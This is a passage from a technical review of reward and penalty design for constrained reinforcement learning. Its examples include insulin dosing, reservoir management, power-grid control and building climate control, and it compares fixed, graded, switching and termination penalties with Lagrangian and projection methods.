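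Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, give the medical reasons for the asymmetry. Too little insulin leads to high glucose and, over time, to chronic complications, while too much causes low glucose, which can lead to coma or death. Low glucose can also develop quickly when a large dose is given without a meal, and a pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

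The units add a complication because the healthy range, 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), leaves far less numerical room below it than above. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Type 1 Diabetes Blood Glucose Control* (2020) points out that a rise from 180 to 250 looks more than three times as large as a fall from 70 to 50, though the two are similarly risky. The paper uses a cost function devised by Boris Kovatchev and colleagues, which corrects for this by taking a logarithm before squaring.

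Fox and colleagues use a harsher function from Magni and colleagues. With b for blood glucose in mg/dL, the reward every five minutes is the negative of

risk(b) = 10 × [3.5506 × (ln(b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) prints this form and uses glucose control to test ways of specifying rewards. The equation in the 2020 paper has a misplaced bracket and a wrong digit. Taken literally, it gives a risk of about 550 at 70 mg/dL and 1,090 at 280, which would reward the controller for pushing glucose down. The corrected version gives 25 at both levels, as Fox and colleagues intended.

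The following values, calculated from the two formulas, show how they differ:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Kovatchev risk | Magni risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36.4 | 84.3 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 56.3 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 25.0 |
| 140 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| 250 | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| 280 | 29.3 | 25.0 |
| 400 | 57.0 | 56.3 |

Kovatchev's function assigns equal risk to both ends of the healthy range, while Magni's assigns about seven times as much risk to the lower end as to the upper. *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares rewards derived from both functions and describes Magni's as more stringent on low glucose. Risk is lowest at about 112 mg/dL in Kovatchev's function and 139 mg/dL in Magni's. Choosing Magni's function therefore builds some safety margin into the target, before any uncertainty about meals or sensors adds more.

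*Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) uses a simpler penalty of 3 per unit of time below 70, 2 above 250, and 1 between 180 and 250. The trade-off is easy to read, since an hour below 70 gets the same penalty as three hours between 180 and 250. But an hour at 40 also gets the same penalty as an hour at 69, so the policy has no incentive to make an unavoidable low less severe.

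### What policies trained on the glucose risk do

Fox and colleagues trained policies for 30 simulated patients and compared them with a PID controller, a standard design that reacts to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Neither the policies nor the PID controller received advance notice of meals. The researchers tuned the PID controller to minimize the same risk function, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

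The learned policies had a median risk of 6.50, against 8.86 for the PID controller. Patients spent a median of 0.73% of their time below 70 mg/dL under the learned policies and 1.98% under the PID controller. For time above 180 mg/dL, the medians were 26.17% and 24.71%. The function rewards this trade of fewer lows for slightly more highs. Fox and colleagues also tried rewarding time in the healthy range and closeness to a target value, and found that the asymmetric function worked best and led to less low glucose. Later work has kept the function. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) uses Magni's function both to train its baseline policy, on recorded data instead of through live trial and error, and to measure its results.

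On its own, however, the function can favor a policy that lets the patient die, because its rewards are never positive and an episode ends when glucose becomes lethal. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Fox and colleagues use, keeping a patient at a risk of 25 forever gives a return of −2,500, while a patient's death stops any further loss. They added a penalty of 100,000 for glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. On six patients, this cut the share of ten-day runs that ended in catastrophic failure (glucose below 5) from 4.2% to 0.2%.

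Choosing the final policy by its risk score was also unsafe. Training produces a new version of the policy after every round, and when Fox and colleagues kept the version with the lowest risk on validation runs, nearly a fifth of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure. They got the rate down to 0.07% by first discarding every version that had let glucose fall below 30 in validation, and only then comparing risk scores. (The simulated patients cannot eat something when they feel faint, as real ones would, so the failure rates overstate the danger.)

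A short test can easily miss rare failures. Policies that Fox and colleagues adapted from one patient to another failed in 20 of 9,000 runs. A smaller test of the same policies, with more than 12 years of simulated data, had no failures. That is about 450 runs, in which one would expect a single failure at that rate, so a clean result was quite likely even though the policies were unsafe. A designer who relies on a safety margin needs a test long enough to measure how often the policy exceeds it.

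### The case for a larger weight

A designer can try to stop overshoots by raising the weight, and this works up to a point. If outcomes were certain, a large enough linear weight could enforce the limit outright. Under uncertainty, a higher weight makes overshoot rarer, as the reservoir table shows, and a weight of 25 is surely too low when a flood could kill people.

Charging more for overshoot keeps the lake lower every week, including weeks when no flood was coming. The lost storage looks modest in the example only because the error can never exceed 1 unit. If the error instead followed a bell curve, which has no such cutoff, with the same standard deviation, a linear weight of 25 would require a margin of 1.02 units and a weight of 10,000 would require 2.15. At the higher weight, the manager gives up more than twice as much stored water, and overshoots still happen about once in 10,000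 weeks.

In diabetes the equivalent harm is high glucose. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) applies a penalty of 15,000 whenever predicted glucose is 39 mg/dL or less, about 400 times the Kovatchev risk at that level. It reports that this forces "highly conservative insulin delivery policies" when glucose is falling and earlier insulin is still active. Caution is right in many of those moments, but when it isn't, the patient's glucose stays high for longer than necessary, which matters for someone who will use the device for decades. Very large penalties can also make learning less stable. Fox and colleagues removed theirs when adapting an already stable policy to a new patient, and found that returns during training became more consistent.

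A larger weight also can't prepare a policy for errors that never occurred in training. If the simulated error never exceeds 1 unit, no weight will produce a margin above 1, because a margin of 1 already prevents every simulated overshoot. If real errors are twice as large as simulated ones, a policy with that margin overshoots one time in four.

The remedy is to train the policy on a wider range of conditions and include the current condition in its input. Suppose half the weeks are calm, with errors of up to 1 unit, and half are stormy, with errors of up to 2. Without a storm forecast, a policy needs a margin of 1.69 every week to keep overshoots at one in 26. With a reliable forecast, it can use 0.92 in calm weeks and 1.85 in stormy ones. The average margin falls to 1.38, so the policy stores more water on average with the same overall frequency of floods.

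Two recent glucose controllers account for uncertainty more directly. *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) combines an asymmetric cost with a term that favours doses whose effects it can predict more precisely, and it discourages large changes from the previous dose for the same meal. Kwon and colleagues leave the trained policy unchanged and add a filter, which they call a shield. The shield forecasts glucose after each candidate dose and steers the policy away from doses forecast to take it below 80 mg/dL, 10 above the clinical limit. If the forecast overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL at most 5% of the time, a dose that passes this check keeps glucose above 70 at least 95% of the time.

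The shield raised time in the healthy range by about 14 percentage points in the best cases among pump users with type 2 diabetes, and by much less for some other groups and algorithms. Its margin is easier to inspect than one built into a penalty weight, because a doctor can see the 10 mg/dL figure and question it. The margin still depends on forecast errors staying as small as expected, and Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

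## Terms that apply only when a required limit is broken

A legal minimum is a sharper boundary than a target. With 2 units in the river the manager is within the law, and with 1.9 the manager is not. Designers usually represent such a limit with a term that is zero until the controller breaks the limit. With v for the violation, the amount by which the controller breaks it, there are four common forms:

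- A *fixed charge* subtracts the same amount for any violation, like the 20 for the river in the running example.
- A *graded charge* subtracts an amount that grows with the violation, such as 10v or 5v².
- A *switching reward* scores a step with one formula inside the limit and a different one outside it.
- *Termination* ends the episode when the controller breaks the limit, usually with a final penalty.

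### A fixed charge is a price

Suppose that in a dry week the river has exactly its required 2 units and the farmers are x units short. Diverting both units to the farmers would cut their shortfall to x − 2, which saves

x² − (x − 2)² = 4x − 4

The penalty for breaking the limit is 20, so diverting the water raises the reward only when the shortfall x is above 6. In a mild drought with a shortfall of 4, diverting would save 12 but incur the penalty of 20, so the policy does not divert. In a severe drought with a shortfall of 8, diverting saves 28, so the policy diverts the water and the riverbed dries out.

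A higher charge moves the threshold. The farmers want 10 units, so a diversion can reduce their loss by at most 36 in one week, and any charge above 36 would protect the river in this example. This works only because the farmers' loss has a maximum. If the law also capped releases to protect a bridge downstream, breaking the cap could keep water off the shore. The flood penalty of 25y² has no maximum, so no fixed charge would outweigh it in every flood.

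A fixed charge also gives the policy no reason to keep a violation small. At a shortfall of 8, diverting one unit saves only 15, which doesn't cover the charge, while diverting both saves 28. The policy takes everything or nothing. (The zero-exponent policy in the 1982 reservoir study cut the farmers off in failing summers for the same reason.)

### Charges that grow with the violation

A penalty of 10v also reaches 20 when the river is empty, but it leads to different behaviour. The first drop diverted reduces the farmers' loss by 2x per unit and adds a penalty of 10 per unit, so the policy starts diverting once x passes 5. It stops when the remaining shortfall falls to 5 or the river is empty. With a penalty of 5v², the first drop adds almost nothing, so the policy takes a little water (x/6 units) in every dry week.

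| Farmers' shortfall if the river keeps its 2 units | Diverted under a fixed charge of 20 | Diverted under 10v | Diverted under 5v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 6.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The squared charge leads to the most frequent violations but never to an empty river. That may be better for the fish, but a court would probably not accept it. A linear charge of 20v would prevent violations in every week of this example, because the farmers' marginal penalty never exceeds 20. No squared charge can do that, whatever its weight. A fixed charge of 20 plus 10v would also work, since emptying the river would then add a charge of 40 and reduce the farmers' penalty by at most 36.

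*GreenLight-Gym* (van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma, 2024) uses linear penalties in a simulated tomato greenhouse. The main reward is the value of the fruit minus the cost of heat, carbon dioxide and light. The penalties apply when the temperature leaves the range 15–34 °C, carbon dioxide leaves 300–1,600 parts per million, or relative humidity leaves 50–85%. The limits partly make up for gaps in the simulator. If a crop model ignores the damage from extreme humidity, a policy trained on profit alone can score well at humidity levels that would ruin real tomatoes.

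To stop the penalties from dominating, van Laatum and colleagues rescale each one to run from 0 to 1, using ranges they set by hand. Those ranges determine the size of the penalty for a given violation. A humidity violation of one percentage point adds a penalty of 0.05 if the range is 20 points, and 0.1 if it is 10. In 60-day tests, both learned controllers incurred much lower penalties than fixed rules did, possibly because opening the roof lowers humidity only after a delay, which the rules did not account for. Van Laatum and colleagues add that better-tuned rules would have been more competitive.

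### Switching to another formula

A switching reward prevents good performance elsewhere from making up for a violation in the same step. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed one for the East China power grid. When a large transmission line into the region fails, the grid is suddenly short of power and its frequency drops. Five regional systems then make up the loss in preset proportions, which often overloads the lines between them. The learned controller instead chooses how much each power plant should change its output. Its reward is:

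reward = E₁ − C/E₂ if no monitored line is overloaded

reward = −D/E₃ − P/E₄ if any monitored line is overloaded

C is the cost of generation or, in another version, the power lost in the grid. D is the sum of the squared overloads, and P is the imbalance, the gap between the power the grid lacked and the power the adjustments supplied. E₁ to E₄ are positive constants.

In the first branch, the constant E₁ makes the score positive, and cheaper generation raises it further. The second branch does not include cost. Its score is negative and rises only as the overloads and the imbalance shrink. For example, if E₁ is 100 and C/E₂ lies between 20 and 60, every step without an overload scores between 40 and 80, and every step with one scores below zero.

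The printed formula includes the power imbalance only in its second branch, so when no line is overloaded, a cheap response that leaves the grid short of power would score better than one that fixes the shortage. The test results don't show this problem. Zhou and colleagues trained five controllers and tested each on 20,000 situations, and all five corrected the frequency every time. Two also cleared every overload, while the other three left overloads in 68, 86 and 16 cases. The code may differ from the printed formula, or another part of the setup may keep the power in balance. Training also included a separate constraint on overloaded lines, with a multiplier adapted during training, so the results can't be attributed to the switch between branches alone.

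A switching reward correctly ranks outcomes that are known in advance, but a policy has to choose between responses whose outcomes are uncertain. With the numbers above, a risky response that scores 80 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise averages 71, which beats a safe response that always scores 60. The safe response would come out ahead only if E₁ exceeded 210. The size of E₁ therefore still determines how much risk of a violation the policy will accept for a higher score.

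Dropping the other terms also has a drawback. Suppose a jammed gate holds the river at 1.9 units for a month. If the reward scores only the river while its limit is broken, the policy earns nothing for sending the farmers water that month. Ignoring the other terms is reasonable during a few minutes of emergency on a power grid, but much less so during a long violation that the controller cannot end.

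### Adding penalties or replacing the reward

*Learning the Optimal Power Flow* (Wolgast and Nieße, 2024) directly compares graded charges with switching rewards. *Optimal power flow* is the problem of running a grid as cheaply as possible without breaking limits such as those on voltage and line loading. The "Summation" reward is the negative sum of the cost and a linear penalty. The "Replacement" reward is an offset k minus the cost when the grid is within its limits, and the negative of the penalty alone when it isn't. Each episode is a single decision, so a policy cannot break a limit now to gain something later.

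Ten policies were trained with each version of the reward on each of two simulated problems, then tested on 6,720 unseen grid states. Summation with the lower of two penalty weights came closest to the cheapest solution but broke limits most often. Replacement with a very large k, set from the worst cost in 1,000 random trials, generally kept the limits best and was worst on cost. It was also unstable. On the larger problem, two of its ten runs produced policies that broke limits in 26% and 69% of the test states.

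The middle options did better, but which was best depended on the problem. On the smaller problem, controlling voltage by adjusting five generators, Summation with a tenfold penalty did better than Replacement with a moderate k on both cost and limits. On the larger problem, setting the output of 42 generators, the two broke limits at similarly low rates (0.126% and 0.097% of cases), and Replacement found cheaper solutions with less variation between runs.

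Wolgast and Nieße attribute the difference to the relationship between cost and violations. In random trials on the smaller problem, cheaper solutions tended to have smaller violations (a correlation of 0.78), so a policy could reduce both at once. On the larger problem, cheaper solutions tended to have larger violations (−0.42), and Replacement prevented the policy from trading cost against violations. They recommend trying both methods, starting with Summation, which they also prefer where small violations are tolerable because its penalty weight gives finer control.

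In a follow-up, *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025), Wolgast and Nieße use a reward with a setting for how much of the cost still counts when the grid is outside its limits, from all of it (Summation) to none (Replacement). Other settings control the penalty weight, a bonus for valid states and a fixed penalty for invalid ones. They used an automatic search to test 100 designs on each of five problems, with three training runs per design.

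As expected, a high penalty weight helped policies stay within the limits but raised costs. Neither the switch nor the fixed charge showed a consistent effect across the five problems, though more runs might have revealed one. On a problem about cutting power to customers, policies trained with the hand-made designs kept breaking limits even with a high penalty weight. Wolgast and Nieße attribute the automatic designs' better results on that problem to training data that included more randomly generated grid states. The best designs did not fully carry over to a different learning algorithm.

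### Why a sharp jump is hard to learn

The critic is a neural network that estimates returns, and such networks fit gradual changes more easily than abrupt ones. Near a large jump, the critic tends to smooth the change, so it overestimates the returns of some forbidden states and underestimates those of some permitted states, and the policy then learns from these wrong estimates.

*A Dynamic Penalty Function Approach for Constraint-Handling in Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo, Zavala and Lee, 2020) first showed this on a known curve with limits at −5 and 5. A fixed penalty of 50 outside the limits made the network fit poorly at the boundary, and the error spread to values inside it. A linear penalty of 50 per unit also distorted the values inside the limits during training. The network did best when the penalty's slope began at 0.1 and doubled in stages up to 50.

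They then trained 100 policies with each method to drive a simulated vehicle to a target position with little acceleration, within limits on position and speed. The fixed penalty and the linear weight were both 20. The gradually raised weight started at 0.05 and doubled whenever the critic's error fell below 30% of its peak, up to 20.

| Result | Fixed | Linear | Gradually raised |
|---|---|---|---|
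| Policies that kept the limits, out of 100 | 82 | 62 | 93 |
| Policies that kept the limits at low cost | 42 | 48 | 83 |
| Average violation by the policies that broke them | 0.948 | 2.051 | 0.137 |

Once the gradually raised weight reaches 20, the penalty has the same formula as the linear one, so the improvement from 48 good policies to 83 comes from easier learning rather than a different incentive. Most policies trained with the fixed charge kept the limits, but almost half of those drove inefficiently, which fits the idea that errors at the boundary make the values inside it less accurate.

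Yoo and colleagues studied one small problem with one learning algorithm, and they did not test whether a lower constant weight would have been enough. Still, a designer whose policy breaks a limit should check whether the penalty is too small or the network has failed to learn it, because raising the penalty helps in the first case but can make the second worse.

### When ending the episode is a reward

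Simulators often end the episode when a robot falls or a grid blacks out. The policy then loses all its future rewards, which deters violations only if those rewards add up to more than zero. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, 100 steps remain, and breaking the limit ends the episode with a penalty of 50. Carrying on gives a return of −100 and stopping at once gives −50, so the best policy breaks the limit immediately. The final penalty has to exceed 100 to prevent this.

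With a discount factor of 0.99 and no final step, carrying on costs

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

so the final penalty must again exceed 100. At a discount factor of 0.999 it must exceed 1,000. A designer who adjusts the discount factor to make a policy more far-sighted can therefore make an adequate penalty inadequate without touching the reward function. Higher running costs have the same effect: for the glucose patient held at a risk of 25, the threshold was 2,500.

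*DERAIL* (2020), a set of test problems for learning algorithms, includes a nearly minimal example. The learner can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Ending the episode is best if every step scores −1, and continuing to alternate is best if every step scores +1.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) finds the same problem in a simulated pendulum and argues that earlier research underemphasized it. It describes two remedies, a penalty for ending the episode and an "alive bonus" for each step that doesn't end it. In the 100-step example with a final penalty of 50, any bonus above 0.5 per step makes continuing the better choice. The reservoir reward would need a much larger bonus. A bonus of 120 a week offsets both the farmers' worst week and the river charge, but no bonus offsets every flood, because the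 flood penalty has no maximum.

Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, designed their reward around this danger. Their controller reconnects lines, generators and loads on a simulated grid with five substations, and a blackout or any unmet demand ends the episode. They warn that heavy penalties could teach it to crash the grid early and avoid further losses. Their reward for an ordinary step is

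(maximum loss − actual loss) / maximum loss

where the maximum loss is the value of all the power generated and the actual loss is the value of the part that never reaches consumers. The electricity price cancels out, leaving the fraction of generated power that consumers receive. Impossible actions score 0. A step that loses 5% of the power scores 0.95, so each extra step of operation raises the return, and a blackout forfeits everything still to come.

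Without any intervention, this grid ran for the full seven days in only three of 20 test scenarios. The best learned controllers kept it running that long in nearly all of them after about 100,000 training steps. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues did not train a version with negative rewards for comparison, so the experiment shows that the design works but not how much it helped.

### How large must the final penalty be?

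*Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that if a policy can avoid failure, a large enough failure penalty makes the optimal controllers safe and as good at the task as the best safe controller.

Chance raises the required size. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a penalty that makes the optimal policy minimize the probability of an unsafe ending:

penalty = (highest reward − lowest reward) × D/C

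D is the longest expected length of an episode under any policy that eventually ends it. C measures control, and is roughly the smallest difference that the choice of policy makes to the chance of a safe ending. With step rewards between −1 and 0, D = 100 and C = 1, the penalty is 100, as in the example above. If C is 0.1, the penalty rises to 1,000, because a policy might have to take 100 more steps to make failure 10 percentage points less likely.

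A designer can't just set a very large penalty to be safe. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for stepping into lava on a small grid, low values produced unsafe policies and high values slowed learning. Their formula also treats every unsafe ending as equally bad. They note that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, but leave such differences to future work.

### Termination by degrees

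Ending an episode at the first small violation can stop a policy from learning how to recover. *CaT* (2024), a method for training legged robots, makes the probability of termination proportional to the size of the violation. The simulated robot keeps moving, but the training program reduces the credit for future rewards by that probability. *SoloParkour* (2024) uses this method to teach a robot to cross obstacles. For softer limits, *SoloParkour* raises the maximum termination probability during training, so the robot can discover agile movements first and learn to make them safely later.

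This version has its own problem with negative rewards. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026), the training program also multiplies the current reward by the probability of not terminating. If a violation has a termination probability of 0.25, a reward of 4 shrinks to 3, as intended. But a penalty of −4 shrinks to −3, so the violation raises the reward for that step. If the violation makes termination certain, the penalty drops to zero.

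Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues rewrite penalties for power use and jerky movement as bounded rewards that are never negative. In a lunar simulation, their four-legged robot broke no hard limits and spent up to ten times less time outside its soft limits than a robot trained without constraints.

### Limits that allow a few violations

Some rules permit some violations. Suppose the river may fall below 2 units on at most five days a year, and the manager now sets the release daily. A policy based only on the lake level and the date acts the same way whether none or all five of those days have been used. It must therefore either be too cautious or risk exceeding the allowance, as *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains for limits on running totals.

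Changing the penalty doesn't solve this. Penalizing every low-flow day also penalizes the five lawful ones. If the penalty starts on the sixth day, the timing is right, but it appears random when the policy's inputs don't include the count of low-flow days.

The remedy is to add a counter to the state. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), the counter starts at the number of violations allowed and falls by one with each violation. The controller fails only if another violation occurs after the counter reaches zero. For the river, the counter would start at 5 and reset each January. The critic can then learn that an unused low-flow day is worth more in March, with the dry season ahead, than in late December, and the policy can save its allowance for the worst days.

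*Saute RL* (2022) applies the same idea to amounts. It adds the remaining safety budget to the state and changes the cost once the budget runs out. Because the starting budget is part of the state, one policy can serve several budgets, which is useful if regulators later change the allowance. The literature review in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a related method, *Simmer*, which changes the budget on a schedule during training to make exploration safer.

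Counters make the learning problem larger. A grid of 100 lake levels and 365 dates has 36,500 states, and a counter from 5 to 0 multiplies that by six, which is manageable. Five such limits, each with its own counter, would multiply the 36,500 states by 7,776.

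## Penalties compared with constraints

A penalty allows a controller to trade violations of a required limit for other rewards, while a constraint specifies the limit separately from the reward. Constraints that limit only an average are weaker than those that apply at every step.

### What each method enforces

A *fixed penalty* reduces the reward by the violation times a weight that stays the same throughout training. The policy stays within the limit only if exceeding it would not increase the total reward after the penalty.

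A *constrained Markov decision process* gives each step a cost, which is kept separate from the reward. The task is to maximise the expected return while keeping the expected total cost within a budget. For the river, the cost could be the violation v, with a budget of 5 units a year. The designer states the limit in units of water and doesn't have to decide how much irrigation a unit of river flow is worth. But the budget applies to the average over all the years that might occur, so a policy can exceed it in dry years if it stays far enough below it in wet ones. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that this guarantee is only statistical and doesn't rule out individual violations.

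The *Lagrangian method* is a common way to solve such a problem. It uses a penalty after all, but the training program adjusts the weight as it goes:

new weight = max(0, old weight + step size × (average cost − budget))

The weight, called a *multiplier*, rises while the policy exceeds the budget and falls while the policy stays below it. The method controls an average, as the problem it solves requires.

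*Projection* changes the action instead of the reward. Before a proposed action reaches the system, the program replaces it with the nearest action that a model predicts will keep the system within the limit. Projection applies at every step from the first day of training, but it is only as reliable as the model. The river's minimum flow is easy to enforce because the release determines the flow directly. The flood mark is harder to enforce because the model has to predict the inflow, and in a big storm there may be no release that keeps the lake low enough.

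### How the shape of a penalty matters

Suppose that each unit of water taken below the river's minimum earns 6 elsewhere in the reward. With a squared penalty of weight w, a violation of v brings a net gain of

6v − wv²

The gain is highest where the marginal penalty, 2wv, equals 6, so v = 3/w. A weight of 3 leaves a violation of 1, a weight of 30 leaves 0.1, and a weight of 300 leaves 0.01. No weight brings the violation to zero, for the same reason that no squared charge could fully protect the river.

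With a linear penalty, the net gain is (6 − w)v, so the policy takes as much water as it can when the weight w is below 6 and none when it is above 6.

The 6 is the limit's *shadow price*, the cost saved per unit when the limit is relaxed slightly. A penalty is *exact* if some finite weight gives the same solution as the constraint itself. The linear penalty is exact here, but the squared one is not. According to *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a chapter of Nocedal and Wright's textbook *Numerical Optimization*, squared penalties are generally inexact, but the leftover violation can be used to estimate the shadow price, because the marginal penalty at the solution approaches that price as the weight grows. A designer who sees a violation of 0.1 at a weight of 30 can therefore estimate the price as 2 × 30 × 0.1 = 6.

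The designer could also raise the penalised limit from 2 units to 2.1, so that a weight of 30 leaves exactly 2 in the river. But this safety margin is right only while the shadow price stays at 6.

### Conditions for an exact penalty

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, give a short proof that a linear penalty is exact under four conditions:

- The objective is concave, meaning that returns never increase as the policy does more of something.
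- The quantity under the limit is convex, so mixing two permitted choices gives another permitted choice.
- At least one choice keeps the limit with room to spare.
- The penalty weight exceeds the shadow price.

The proof first sets the penalty weight equal to the shadow price. Under the first three conditions, no choice then scores higher than the best one that keeps the limit. With any larger weight, every choice that violates the limit scores strictly lower than that one. Without the curvature conditions, the result in Nocedal and Wright's chapter is only local. The constrained solution scores higher than nearby choices, but a distant choice with a large violation might still beat it.

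In a reservoir, the shadow price changes from week to week. When the farmers are x units short, the river's water is worth 2x to them at the margin, which is 6 in a mild drought and 18 in a severe one. The penalty weight must exceed the highest shadow price that can occur. As with the fixed charge, no linear penalty weight is large enough to enforce a cap on releases in every flood.

When a limit must hold at every instant and not only at separate steps, a theorem in *Exact Penalty Functions for Optimal Control Problems II* (2019) also requires the shadow price to be spread over time instead of concentrated at single moments.

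Even where an exact weight exists, the designer rarely knows it in advance. Wu and Braatz (2024), in *An Execution-time-certified QP Algorithm for ℓ1 penalty-based Soft-constrained MPC*, mention a way to calculate a sufficient weight by solving a series of optimisation problems, but find it complicated and suggest tuning the weight instead. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that a small weight can make the penalty inexact and that a large one can cause other problems.

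Milosevic and colleagues explain that a small constrained Markov decision process becomes a linear problem when written in terms of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so the curvature conditions hold. These conditions generally fail when the problem is written in terms of a neural network's parameters, so training can stop at a poor policy even if the penalty weight is high enough.

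### Heating and cooling with a model

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compares penalties with constraints while keeping most other things equal. The task comes from the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition in which one controller runs the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of commercial buildings it has not encountered before.

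The controller chooses new settings every five minutes. Its score, where lower is better, is 0.6 times comfort loss plus 0.2 times energy cost plus 0.2 times carbon emissions. Comfort loss grows linearly until a zone of the building is 5 °C outside its comfort band, so the score contains a linear penalty.

Chen and colleagues began with *model predictive control*, which uses a model to predict the outcome of each possible action and picks the best. The hard version considers only actions predicted to keep every zone in its band and chooses the cheapest. The soft version considers all actions and adds a penalty of w for each degree outside the band. The table gives the scores in thousandths.

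| Treatment of comfort | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Soft, w = 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Soft, w = 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Soft, w = 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Soft, w = 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

At the highest weight, the two versions score the same, as the theory predicts. At a weight of 3,000, the soft version starts to maintain comfort less well, and at 1,000 it hardly maintains comfort at all.

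These results also give an estimate of the shadow price. On the training scenarios, lowering the weight from 10,000 to 3,000 saved 0.22 thousandths of energy and carbon and added 1.47 thousandths of comfort loss, before weighting. The shadow price is therefore about 0.15 units of energy and carbon per unit of comfort loss avoided. The score's comfort weight of 0.6 is about 3.9 times as high, so under this score keeping everyone comfortable is worth the extra energy and carbon. The estimate is an average over many buildings and hours, and the shadow price can be much higher at particular times.

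That variation explains why a weight of 10,000, the best choice in training by 0.2%, scored 3.9% worse than the hard constraint on the 48 unseen buildings. The loss was 11.6% in Phoenix, 4.9% in Minneapolis, and zero in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. Only six buildings did more than 1% worse.

The hard constraint's advantage is that it has no weight to choose. A penalty weight of 100,000 did as well as the hard constraint on both sets, so a designer willing to give up 0.2% in training would have avoided the loss. On the competition's hidden buildings, even a weight of 10,000 matched the hard constraint (0.01184 against 0.01185), though the competition reports only one overall number per entry.

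### The same task with learned policies

Chen and colleagues then trained policies with PPO in three versions. The fixed-penalty version used the competition's score as its reward. The Lagrangian version started from the same reward and raised the comfort weight whenever the average comfort loss exceeded a threshold. The projection version replaced each proposed action with the nearest one predicted to keep the zone in its band.

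The next table shows the average loss, again in thousandths, on the first seven days of four scenarios held out from training. The part due to discomfort is in brackets.

| Training steps | Runs per version | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 150,000 | 3 | 68.8 (11.3) | 67.1 (8.7) | 54.0 (0.12) |
| 400,000 | 3 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
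| 1,200,000 | 2 | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3,000,000 | 2 | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

Projection kept people comfortable from the start, so early training could focus on saving energy. The Lagrangian version matched it by 1.2 million steps and then outperformed it. Soon afterward, the projected policies began to use more energy and emit more carbon, including on the training scenarios, while comfort held steady.

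Chen and colleagues have not found the cause. They suggest that PPO may credit the action the policy proposed when the building received a different one. The optimiser restart at 1.2 million steps is a less likely explanation because the decline was gradual.

The controller trained with the fixed penalty never learned to keep the limit reliably, even though the penalty's weight was well above the estimated shadow price. Exactness describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. Chen and colleagues suspect that the signal was too diluted because all the zones in a building shared one reward.

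The Lagrangian version's weight never settled. It climbed to 61 in one run and 50 in the other, because comfort loss in training fell below the threshold only in rounds when the building was almost empty. In effect, the penalty kept growing, much like the gradually raised weight in the vehicle experiment by Yoo and colleagues. Chen and colleagues did not test a fixed penalty with a weight that high, so the Lagrangian version may have performed better because its weight was large, not because the weight adapted.

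The ranking of the versions is also uncertain because each had only two or three runs. Their results overlapped at 400,000 steps. At 3 million steps, the two Lagrangian runs scored 21 and 35, and the two projection runs scored 58 and 56. All three versions did far worse than the model-based controllers on the hidden buildings, where the best learned policy scored 0.0354, about three times the 0.01185 achieved with the hard constraint.

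### Why a Lagrangian weight can swing

An adaptive weight can also go up and down without settling. Suppose violations of the river's minimum are allowed to average 0.5 units a week, and the policy can take up to 2 units, each worth 6. Training starts with a weight of 1 and a step size of 0.8.

While the weight is below 6, the policy takes both units. That is 1.5 over the allowance, so the weight rises by 1.2 each round, from 1 to 2.2, 3.4, 4.6, 5.8 and then 7.0. At 7.0 the policy takes nothing, and the weight falls by 0.4 a round, to 6.6, 6.2 and 5.8, when the policy takes both units again. In this cycle, one round in four has a violation of 2, so the average over rounds is exactly 0.5. But no single round's policy has a violation of 0.5, and the policy the designer ends up with depends on when training stops.

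The swings are usually milder when the gain from each further unit shrinks, because the policy then changes gradually with the weight, but they still occur in practice. In *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute them to the weight responding only after a violation and taking time to reach the right value. In *P2BPO*, Dey, Dasgupta and Dey (2024) report that results depend heavily on the starting weight and the step size. In their tests, the constraint costs of a Lagrangian version of PPO rose and fell like a sine wave.

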